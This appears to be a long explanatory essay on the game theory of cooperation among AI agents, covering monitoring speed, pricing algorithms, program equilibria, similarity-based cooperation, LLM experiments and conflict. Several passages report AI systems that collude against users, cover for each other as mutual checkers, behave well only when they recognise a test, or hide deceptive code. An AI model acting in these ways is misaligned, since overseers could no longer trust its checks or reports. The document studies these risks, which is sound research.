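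Delayed reporting can help without slowing down the agents' actions. Suppose the agents can still change their behaviour every minute, but learn only every four hours whether they had any successes. A single threat to punish four hours without a success then covers all 240 minutes. Very patient agents can average a payoff of about 2, twice what they get from mutual defection. This is less than they get with four-hour rounds, because an agent can now cheat for just a few minutes at a time. The threat would fail if the agents saw each success as it happened, because after the first one they could cheat safely until the four hours were up.

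### Steady noise

Alarms and successes are sudden events, but many signals, such as prices, change continuously. Sannikov and Skrzypacz study two firms that sell the same product and would both earn more if both produced less. Neither firm sees the other's output, only a market price that depends on their total output and on random noise that arrives continuously. As the time between their decisions shrinks towards zero, the most they can earn in equilibrium falls to what they would earn without collusion.

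Suppose that cheating lowers the average price over a day by one standard deviation of the noise. Over an hour, it lowers the average by only a fifth of a standard deviation, and over a minute by about a fortieth. Once rounds are short, making them a hundred times shorter cuts the gain from cheating for one round to a hundredth, but cuts the chance of a false alarm in each round only to about a tenth. With a hundred times as many rounds, the firms start about ten times as many price wars by mistake.

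If the time between decisions stays fixed, enough patience still brings the firms close to full collusion. Patience and speed therefore have opposite effects here, although both bring δ closer to 1. Collusion is most profitable at some intermediate speed, where firms reply fast enough to limit the gain from cheating but rounds are long enough for the price to be informative.

In one simulation, anyone looking at a chart of prices could tell whether the firms were colluding, yet collusion was impossible. The firms can't sustain it by judging prices over a long period, because each firm sees the early prices and adjusts its output. After a run of high prices, for example, a firm can overproduce with little risk that the average price will look suspiciously low.

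Fines do not solve the problem either. The price falls by the same amount whichever firm overproduces, so the firms can't tell from the price which one to fine. If firm A pays firm B whenever the price is low, A has a reason to limit its output, but B has a reason to overproduce.

The cartel of companies producing lysine, an amino acid, ran into this difficulty. It first tried to keep to a target price. When prices fell, European executives blamed the American producer ADM, and an ADM executive replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's output every month, and any company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly reports provided information more slowly than market prices did, but they showed which company had cheated.

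Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*. Participants chose output levels and saw noisy prices, and the experimenters varied how long participants had to wait before changing output. Under imperfect monitoring, being able to react faster no longer helped participants collude.

### Agents of unequal speed

When two agents react at different speeds, each one's temptation to cheat depends on how quickly the other can react. Suppose A reacts within a second and B within a day. B can profit from cheating for only a second, but A can profit for a day. With grim trigger, cooperation is therefore stable only if B's reaction time is below 0.69/r, and making A even faster would not reduce A's temptation to cheat.

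Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, document that some online retailers already change prices more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. They recorded hourly prices for allergy drugs at five large American retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two once a week. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest changed theirs more often over the next three days. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one for the same product, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

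Brown and MacKay explain these differences without collusion, since no firm in their model rewards or punishes another. A slow retailer knows that its fast rival will undercut whatever price it sets, so it gains less from a low price. It charges more, which lets the fast retailer charge more too while staying cheaper. In their model, fitted to the market's average prices and shares, this raised prices by 5% and profits by 10% above the competitive level, where all five retailers set prices at the same time.

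A fast agent can also use its speed to dictate terms. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm that commits for a long time to a pricing algorithm that reacts instantly. Its slower rival cares only about profit in the current period, so the usual threat of losing future cooperation has no effect on it. In the paper's numerical example, both firms charge 1 and earn 0.75 each when they compete. If they colluded to maximise their joint profit, both would charge 2 and earn 1 each. Instead, the fast firm programs its algorithm to charge 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and to undercut the rival at once if it charges anything else, so the rival can do no better than charge 2.15.

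The fast firm then earns 1.21 and its rival 0.76. Together they capture nearly all the gains available from collusion, but almost none go to the slower firm. This result requires both speed and commitment. With only one of them, neither firm's price rises above 1.14. The rival does not need to understand the algorithm; the firms quickly reached the same outcome in Brown and MacKay's simulations when the rival set prices by a learning rule. Consumers can be worse off than under full collusion.

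### Fast agents with good and bad information

Speed should help AI agents cooperate when they can see a reliable record of each other's actions, such as payments on a shared ledger, because they are then in much the same position as the students in the continuous games.

Agents that share a computer network may see only the total load on it. If one agent takes slightly more than its share, the others can't easily distinguish the extra load from ordinary fluctuations, and checking every millisecond creates more opportunities for false alarms. They might cooperate better if they saw the load less often, provided that none of them could look early. But if agents can already see each other's actions clearly, seeing them less often would only give a cheat more time to profit.

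Greater intelligence would not necessarily remove the problem. The firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model already use the best available statistical test, and collusion still fails because the price contains too little information about what each firm did. Agents in that position would need better data, such as a log of each agent's actions.

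## Can agents that read each other's code cooperate in a single encounter?

Two agents that will never meet again cannot reward or punish each other later, so in a single Prisoner's Dilemma both defect, however fast they react. This changes if each can read the other's decision procedure before either acts, because if one is going to defect, the other can see this in its code and respond within the same encounter.

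Game theorists model this as a program game, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the usual payoffs for those actions. Programs must eventually stop and produce an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though others had studied the same setting since the 1980s.

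The model assumes that the submitted program makes the decision. A player that could read its partner's code and then override its own program would face the ordinary dilemma again.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's example, usually known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

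Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls this equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise in practice. An extra space or a different variable name would make two such programs defect on each other. Developers who have not agreed on the exact code beforehand will almost never write identical programs, even if they all want to cooperate.

### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program will do, however that program is written. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches all mathematical proofs up to some maximum length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If DupocBot finds such a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

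No program can exploit DupocBot as long as DupocBot's proof system proves only true statements. If the other program always defects, the statement "it will cooperate" is false, so it has no proof and DupocBot defects. DupocBot does cooperate with a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that the program will cooperate.

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, the two cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is harder to see because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about the first. That looks like an endless regress that should end in mutual defection.

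Let C be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If a proof of C exists, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. The proof system can establish this much just by examining DupocBot's code. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Construct a statement L that reads "if L is provable, then C is true". Logic allows this kind of self-reference, much as a program can print its own code.
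2. Suppose that L is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of C.
3. So if L is provable, C is provable. And if C is provable, C is true, as DupocBot's code shows. Therefore, if L is provable, C is true.
4. That is exactly what L states, so the argument has just proved L.
5. Since L is provable, step 2 gives a proof of C. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

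DupocBot searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, so it needs a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length. Andrew Critch published one in 2019. It guarantees cooperation if the maximum length is large enough.

Mutual cooperation between two DupocBots is a program equilibrium. Each player gets 3, and a player who switches to a program that defects gets only 1, because the other player's DupocBot also defects.

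The same logic can also support defection. CupodBot, or "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", sounds friendlier than DupocBot because it cooperates by default. But two copies of CupodBot defect on each other, since the five steps work equally well with "cooperates" replaced by "defects". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another of the same length. If both programs made the same choice, the swap would show that both also made the opposite choice in the same match, which is impossible. So they must act differently, and since nothing can exploit DupocBot, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

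DupocBot fails to exploit a program that always cooperates, getting 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot tries to correct this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. But many programs defect only because their search for a proof has failed, and proving that a search fails can take longer than the search itself. Duclaux and colleagues show that whether two PrudentBots with limited searches cooperate depends on whether such proofs fit within the limit, a question tied to an unsolved problem in logic.

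### Cooperating by simulation

Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies whatever the other does.

When two copies of the program meet, A simulates B, which may simulate A, and so on. The chain ends because every run has a chance ε of cooperating without starting another simulation. The chain averages 1/ε runs. If ε is 0.05, that is 20 runs, and the chance of needing more than 100 is about 0.6%. The last run always cooperates, and each earlier run copies the result of the run it started, so both programs cooperate.

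Against a program that always defects, this one cooperates with probability ε and otherwise sees the defection and copies it. The defector earns

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This does not beat the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 1/2. With ε at 0.05, the defector earns only 1.2.

Programs that defect occasionally are harder to deter. Suppose a program defects at random with a small probability *q*. It gains 2 each time it defects on a cooperator, or about 2*q* on average. But its partner's simulation of it also produces a defection with probability *q*, so the partner defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*, and the program loses 3 each time that happens. Defecting occasionally is therefore unprofitable only if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, or ε ≤ 1/3. With ε at 1/2, a program that defects half the time would earn 3.125.

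The limit of 1/3 is the same as the limit on forgiveness for generous tit for tat between very patient agents. Oesterheld compares his program's ε chance of cooperating to tit for tat's friendly first move, and the simulation to the "last round". He also shows how to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for a single encounter.

The program responds only to behaviour, so differences in wording do not matter. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium if one player submits this program and the other submits a proof-based program like DupocBot.

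The program's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that it can take a long time to run. A smaller ε reduces what a defector can gain but makes the chain of simulations longer. The problem is worse in larger groups. With three agents, each run either cooperates immediately, with probability ε, or simulates the other two agents, so it starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average. The expected total is finite only if ε is above 1/2, which means the program would cooperate unconditionally more than half the time.

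### Defection and unfair splits

Program games have a folk theorem much like the one for repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program equilibrium can produce any result that the players could reach by choosing their actions, at random if necessary, as long as each gets more than 1, the payoff from mutual defection. The players do not need to be patient, because any punishment happens within the same encounter.

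Such programs can sustain even the unfair arrangement described earlier for repeated games, in which B always cooperates and A defects half the time. If each program defects whenever the other's text departs from the arrangement, B does best by accepting its average of 1.5, because any other program would get B at most 1. In the repeated game, this required a δ of about 0.85, but here it works even if the agents never meet again.

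Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than to submit one too. The players therefore still have to settle on one of many equilibria.

### Which programs survive?

Duclaux and colleagues studied this choice with a library of programs whose behaviour they could determine exactly. They wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. More than half of these lines show that the proof system can verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work, which researchers studying DupocBot had previously assumed.

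The full library has twelve programs. Two always play a fixed move, four simulate their opponents against simple test programs, and six search for proofs. These make 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. The researchers proved the outcome of 69, and the other nine depend on the unsolved problem about failed searches. In their main analysis, they assumed that the proofs in those nine cases are too long to find.

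The twelve-program game uses payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and players can choose among programs at random. It has 69 extreme equilibria, and every other equilibrium is a mixture of these. The 69 fall into three groups, in which mutual cooperation occurs with probability 1, 11/18 (about 61%) and 0.

The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 populations, each starting from a random mixture of the twelve programs, ended in full cooperation. The same happened with smaller libraries of seven and eight programs, but with ten programs only 97.5% of populations ended that way. The ten-program library included a "troll" that defects on DupocBot but cooperates with almost every other program, even constant defectors, which helps defectors survive while DupocBot is rare. The full library also includes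 another proof-based cooperator, which the troll does not defect on, and with it every population again ended in full cooperation.

Proof-based programs can sustain cooperation even when they are in the minority. In one cooperative equilibrium of the eight-program library, each player chooses DupocBot a third of the time and an unconditional cooperator two thirds of the time. A constant defector would earn 3 from the unconditional cooperator and 0 from DupocBot, averaging 2, the same as everyone else. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players would have to choose DupocBot at least half the time.

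### When programs see only part of each other

In practice, an agent may know only roughly what kind of program it faces. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial transparency by giving each program probabilities for its possible opponents instead of the opponent's code, such as a 70% chance that the opponent is DupocBot and a 30% chance that it always defects. The program cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, which they call "caution".

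They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 (it reveals nothing) to 1 (it identifies the program exactly). In one version of the experiment, programs are harder to tell apart if they behave alike, and in the other if their code looks alike. These are the lowest levels of transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium in the eight-program library:

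| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above the same transparency levels, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about 20% of the time. More transparency thus increased how much cooperation could be sustained in equilibrium and how much populations reached through selection.

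The sharp thresholds depend partly on the assumption about failed searches. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still prevailed at high transparency, but some cautious programs could cooperate at certain low transparency levels and not at intermediate ones. The library is also small and chosen by hand, and all programs in a game share the same level of caution.

Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger. They worry mainly about AI systems assigned to check each other's work, for which cooperating would mean covering up for each other. Letting these systems learn less about each other could make them safer.

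### When simulation makes things worse

Being readable can also hurt the agents themselves. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and see exactly what it will do.

In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the AI is honest, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If it cheats, Bobble gets all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects to be cheated and walks away. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI before deciding. In the better equilibrium, the AI cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000.

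Some cheating remains because Alice would stop paying for simulations if the AI were always honest, and Bobble could then cheat safely. If simulation cost only $1,000, the AI would cheat 1% of the time, but Alice would simulate just as often as before. In another equilibrium, Alice still walks away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, cheap enough simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both.

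In another of their examples, simulation prevents cooperation. Two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100 units. The second partner then protects its share with a four-letter password. If the first tried to steal the money by guessing among the 456,976 possible passwords, it would almost certainly fail and go to prison. But if the first can simulate the second cheaply, it can learn the password. The second foresees the theft and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100 units.

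Simulation can even hurt the player that uses it. In one game, A gets 2 and B gets 1 when A cannot simulate B. If A can simulate B, B may switch to another action because it knows that A will see the switch and adapt. A then gets 1 and B gets 2. This can happen even if simulation is free and optional. The fast pricing algorithms in the last section gained in a similar way, because their rivals could see their commitments and adapt to them.

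### Language models that read and write programs

Until recently, experts had to write the programs for such games by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could do it. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Much stronger models are now available.

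Agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, then wrote programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, after which each agent saw the other's code and wrote a new program for the next match. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive their opponents where useful.

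The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents, and cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two kinds. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, one deceptive agent planned to hide a search for the best move inside a function that looked harmless.

The programs made the most use of their opponents' code in the first match. After that, they relied increasingly on what had happened in play, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit for tat. This suggests that the agents had little need to read code once repetition gave them an easier way to cooperate. The experiment therefore does not show how they would behave in a single encounter.

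In a simulation of evolution based on the agents' scores, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, the agents that maximised their own score always took over.

In a smaller test, closer to Tennenholtz's idea, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. The model wrote the programs in each pair independently, and they cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But both programs had nearly the same instructions, so they were more alike than programs from unrelated developers would be.

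### Are neural networks readable enough?

Most advanced AI agents run on neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these weights are not readable in any useful sense because they lack clear structure, many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, and feeding one network's weights into another would take far too much computation.

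CliqueBot only needs to check whether two files are identical, which is as easy for a network as for any other program. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory and the tools it can use, so those would have to match too. DupocBot, by contrast, needs a proof of what the other agent will do, and nobody may be able to find one for a large network.

Simulation is more practical because it requires running the network but not understanding it. However, the simulated agent must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation, and Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as agents grow more capable. A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues covers the case where each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes a different action. An example of such a replacement is an agent that behaves well whenever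 it recognises a test and does as it likes otherwise. In this case, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are the equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

Agents could avoid these problems by leaving the decision to a short program that both can read. Lin and colleagues propose writing agents' strategies as source code and using language models to interpret them. The interpretation would not have to be perfect. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they judge the other to be a conditional cooperator, and each is right 85% of the time, independently of the other. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, they average about 2.83. A program that always defects would average 1.6 against them if they recognised it 85% of the time. It could earn more by disguising itself, but it would exceed 2.83 only if it fooled them more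 than about 46% of the time.

Even a perfectly readable program is useless as evidence if a different program makes the decision. Kovařík and colleagues warn that an agent might show its partner fake code, or change the code after sharing it. An agent that hands a decision to a short program therefore also has to show that it cannot take the decision back. The same commitment problem arises in bargaining and contracts.

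## Do agents that are alike cooperate more easily?

Agents that cannot read each other's code may still know that they are very similar. Two companies might use the same model to negotiate, so that each agent faces a near copy of itself. CliqueBot also relied on similarity, but it could check its partner's code before acting. Suppose instead that each agent knows only that the other faces the same choice and thinks in the same way.

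### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that this knowledge is enough to make cooperation rational. If reasoning alone settles what to do, everyone who reasons correctly about the same problem must reach the same answer, just as two pupils who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. Two such players will either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so both should cooperate. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way, rely on each other to do so, rely on each other to rely on it, and so on. Randomising would not help, because if both cooperate with the same probability *x*, each expects 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which is highest when *x* is 1.

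In 1983 Hofstadter put the problem to twenty friends, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Each friend made one choice that applied to all nineteen others, so each would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Even the cooperators whose reasons he quotes had not followed his argument. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector.

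### How alike is alike enough?

Hofstadter's argument assumes that the players are certain to choose alike. Suppose instead that the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 3*p*, because a partner that does not match defects. Defecting is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better if

3*p* > *p* + 5(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 5/7, or about 71%. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

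The psychologist Ilan Fischer's theory of subjective expected relative similarity gives the same threshold, where *p* is how similar a player feels to the other. In an experiment with 215 students, those led to see their partner as similar cooperated 47% of the time, compared with 29% for those led to see little similarity.

The calculation supports cooperating only if an agent's own choice is informative about its partner's. A high rate of agreement, which is easy to confuse with a high *p*, is not enough. If two agents each defect 97.5% of the time, independently of each other, they make the same choice in about 95% of games, yet an agent that cooperated would face a defector 97.5% of the time.

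### Evidence or cause?

Causal decision theorists reject the calculation even for perfect copies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent should consider what an act brings about, not what it is a sign of. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, so the usual case for defecting still applies. *Causal decision theory* (Joyce 2016) presents this as a standard argument about a prisoner and his twin, in which the prisoner spends less time in jail by informing on his twin, whatever the twin does.

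The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take or leave a visible $1,000. The person also gets a closed box, which contains $1 million only if a predictor expected the person to leave the $1,000. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives two prisoners a similar choice. Each can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million only if the other leaves the $1,000. The partner takes the place of the predictor and can be a poor one, since with these payoffs the threshold for *p* is only 50.05%. Lewis himself would take the $1,000 however alike the prisoners were, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million. He grants that those who disagree are justified in believing that people who leave the $1,000 will probably get the million.

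Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected result, given that one performs it. Its defenders can point out that the causal argument resembles a known mistake. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she will have more fun if she doesn't study, whether she passes or fails her exam. Her reasoning fails because passing depends on studying. Evidential theorists hold that a copy's choice is not independent of one's own either. Causal theorists reply that studying causes the student to pass, whereas cooperating has no effect on the other copy.

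Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third view, functional decision theory. It holds that when exact copies run the same procedure on the same inputs, their choices are the single result of one computation, as when two calculators do the same sum. On this view, an agent should choose the result that would be best if it appeared everywhere the procedure runs, and statistical correlation alone is not a reason to cooperate. The theory fits exact software copies well, but it is harder to say whether agents that are only roughly alike run the same procedure.

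Two copies that reason causally would both defect and get 1 each, while two that reason in either of the other ways would get 3 each. This doesn't settle which way of reasoning is right, since a causal theorist can reply that each copy did as well as it could against the partner it had. But a developer who trains one model for both sides can avoid the puzzle. The training causes both agents' choices, so even causal reasoning favours training the model to cooperate with its copies.

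### Agents that see only a difference score

When different people design the two agents, cooperation based on likeness can still be an ordinary Nash equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) models two owners who each submit a policy, a rule for choosing an action. Before acting, each policy receives a noisy number that measures how different the two policies are. An owner who submits a less cooperative policy changes that number, and so changes what the other policy does.

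In the simplest version, each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so A defects 20% of the time and B 10%. Small changes like this are unprofitable only if A loses at least twice as much when B defects as it gains by defecting itself.

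With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, A loses 3 and gains 1. The loss is more than twice the gain, so full cooperation is an equilibrium. With the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, full cooperation is not an equilibrium, because A still loses 3 but gains 2. Two agents with those payoffs and this score could sustain cooperation at most two thirds of the time, which gives each about 2.56.

Other scores can do better. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with the right score, any individually rational outcome can be an equilibrium, as in the folk theorems for repeated games and program games. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. But they show that natural scores rule out many unfair outcomes, provided the scores treat both players alike, are lowest for copies and reveal little about very different policies. Under these conditions, in symmetric games where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's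 payoff, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium unless another equilibrium is better for both. If the payoffs were unequal, the player with less could gain by copying the other's policy.

Neural networks had difficulty learning to cooperate this way. In the experiment, two networks played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating meant producing a complicated pattern that a network was unlikely to find by chance. Mutual cooperation gave each network −1 and mutual defection gave each −5. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other, and in all 26 runs that started from random networks, they ended up at or near mutual defection. A network benefits from cooperating with similar partners only if its partner already does the same, so neither network could improve its score by starting.

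In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random opponents, and learned to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. After this practice the networks cooperated almost fully, but they lost part of that cooperation once they began adapting to each other. The pairs reached partial cooperation in 26 runs, and the average payoff across all 28 was −2.77, a little over half of the possible gain.

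### What language models do when told they are alike

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

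For these payoffs, Fischer's threshold is 75%, assuming that a partner that does not match does the opposite. The models' written reasoning more often assumed that such a partner would defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 1, which lowers the threshold to 50%. When the researchers made cooperation more valuable, so that this threshold fell to 20%, three models cooperated almost always once scores reached 10% to 30%. These models therefore seem to have weighed the payoffs, not just responded to friendly wording.

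The agents were much worse at judging whether a score meant anything. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when told in the prompt that the scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Someone could therefore exploit agents like these by making up a score.

Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. The models achieved about 72% of the possible gain over mutual defection when the scores came from moral or personality questions, but they almost always defected when the scores came from a very hard knowledge test, on which their answers often differed. When the models instead rated how alike they were based on each other's answers and reasoning, they gave high ratings even on the knowledge test. Larger groups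 also cooperated much less, although in the researchers' theory the threshold for their three-player game is also 50%.

Simply telling a model that it faces itself has less consistent effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models, all now outdated, play a 20-round game. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by 60% before the players split it equally. The researchers told some models that they faced "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they faced themselves.

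In the first study, three of the four models tended to contribute less to a supposed copy when instructed to prioritise collective welfare, and more when instructed to be selfish. The differences reached 4 points a round. With reworded prompts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 generally contributed less to supposed copies. But when four real copies of Sonnet 4 were instructed to value mutual benefit and played together, they contributed up to 2.5 points more if told that they were copies. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons with real copies were statistically significant. The models also played twenty rounds, so they had time to reward and punish each other, which makes the effect of likeness hard to isolate.

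Whether agents cooperate may depend on how closely they expect their choices to match, rather than on whether they share a name. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy.

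Agents may also work out for themselves how alike they are. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents planning ahead in simple social dilemmas consistently settled into stable cooperation. In their explanation, an agent infers from its partner's behaviour that the two are similar, then treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that its partner will cooperate too. They call the result an embedded equilibrium because each agent models itself as part of the world it is predicting.

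### When likeness does not help

Agents that make the same choice may both defect. In the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, for example, two copies of GPT-5.4 mini would have been perfectly alike and would have earned a payoff of 1 each. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic has also observed similar agents defecting at the same time.

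Agents that are alike can also share doubts. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody does, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others will do so, so each must be about 89% likely to hold back. A player who notices a slight doubt in itself has to expect the others to have it too, which is a reason to doubt more. Hofstadter suspected that cleverer players would go through this reasoning faster.

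Similarity between agents is a danger when their cooperation harms outsiders. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users. Such agents may need to know little about each other. One form of partial transparency that concerns Duclaux and colleagues is an agent knowing only that its partner comes from the same model family.

Being alike can also hurt agents when they need to act differently. In Bach or Stravinsky, one agent must hold out for its favourite concert while the other gives way. Two copies that do not randomise will both hold out or both give way, and each will get 0. If they randomise using the same rule, they do best by holding out half the time, which gives each an average of 0.75. To do better, they need something that tells them apart, such as a coin toss that both can see.

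## Why might powerful agents fight when a deal would leave both better off?

Two agents that both hold out in Bach or Stravinsky only miss a concert, but powerful agents can also fight over what they disagree about, through war, sabotage, price wars or lawsuits. Fighting uses up resources they could have divided, so it is puzzling that agents who understand their own interests ever fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examined this puzzle for states, and researchers who study conflict between AI systems have built on its answer.

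### Why some deal should beat fighting

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a block of computing capacity. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole prize, and each loses 0.1 to the fighting whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, so both do better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If A would win with probability *p*, and the two agents would lose *a* and *b* by fighting, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, the total loss from fighting, so more destructive weapons leave more room for a deal.

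When one agent is stronger, there is still a range of deals that both prefer to fighting. If A would win four times in five, those deals give A a share between 0.7 and 0.9, so B gets less than it would if they were equally strong.

Fearon points out that without a court or police force, nothing stops states from attacking each other, but this doesn't explain why they would go to war when a settlement would leave both better off.

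His result requires that the agents dislike gambling or are indifferent to it, and that fighting harms them. Some AI agents might not meet these conditions. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton warns that training could produce spiteful artificial general intelligences (AGIs, AI systems with broad abilities at human level or better) if it selects those that score best relative to their opponents. If each agent subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, the range in the example shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.47–0.53. If each cares only about how far ahead it is, the range vanishes, because a fight that hurts both equally leaves neither worse off by its own measure. Clifton considers such extreme preferences unlikely, but milder versions make every other cause of conflict more dangerous.

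### Private information and bluffing

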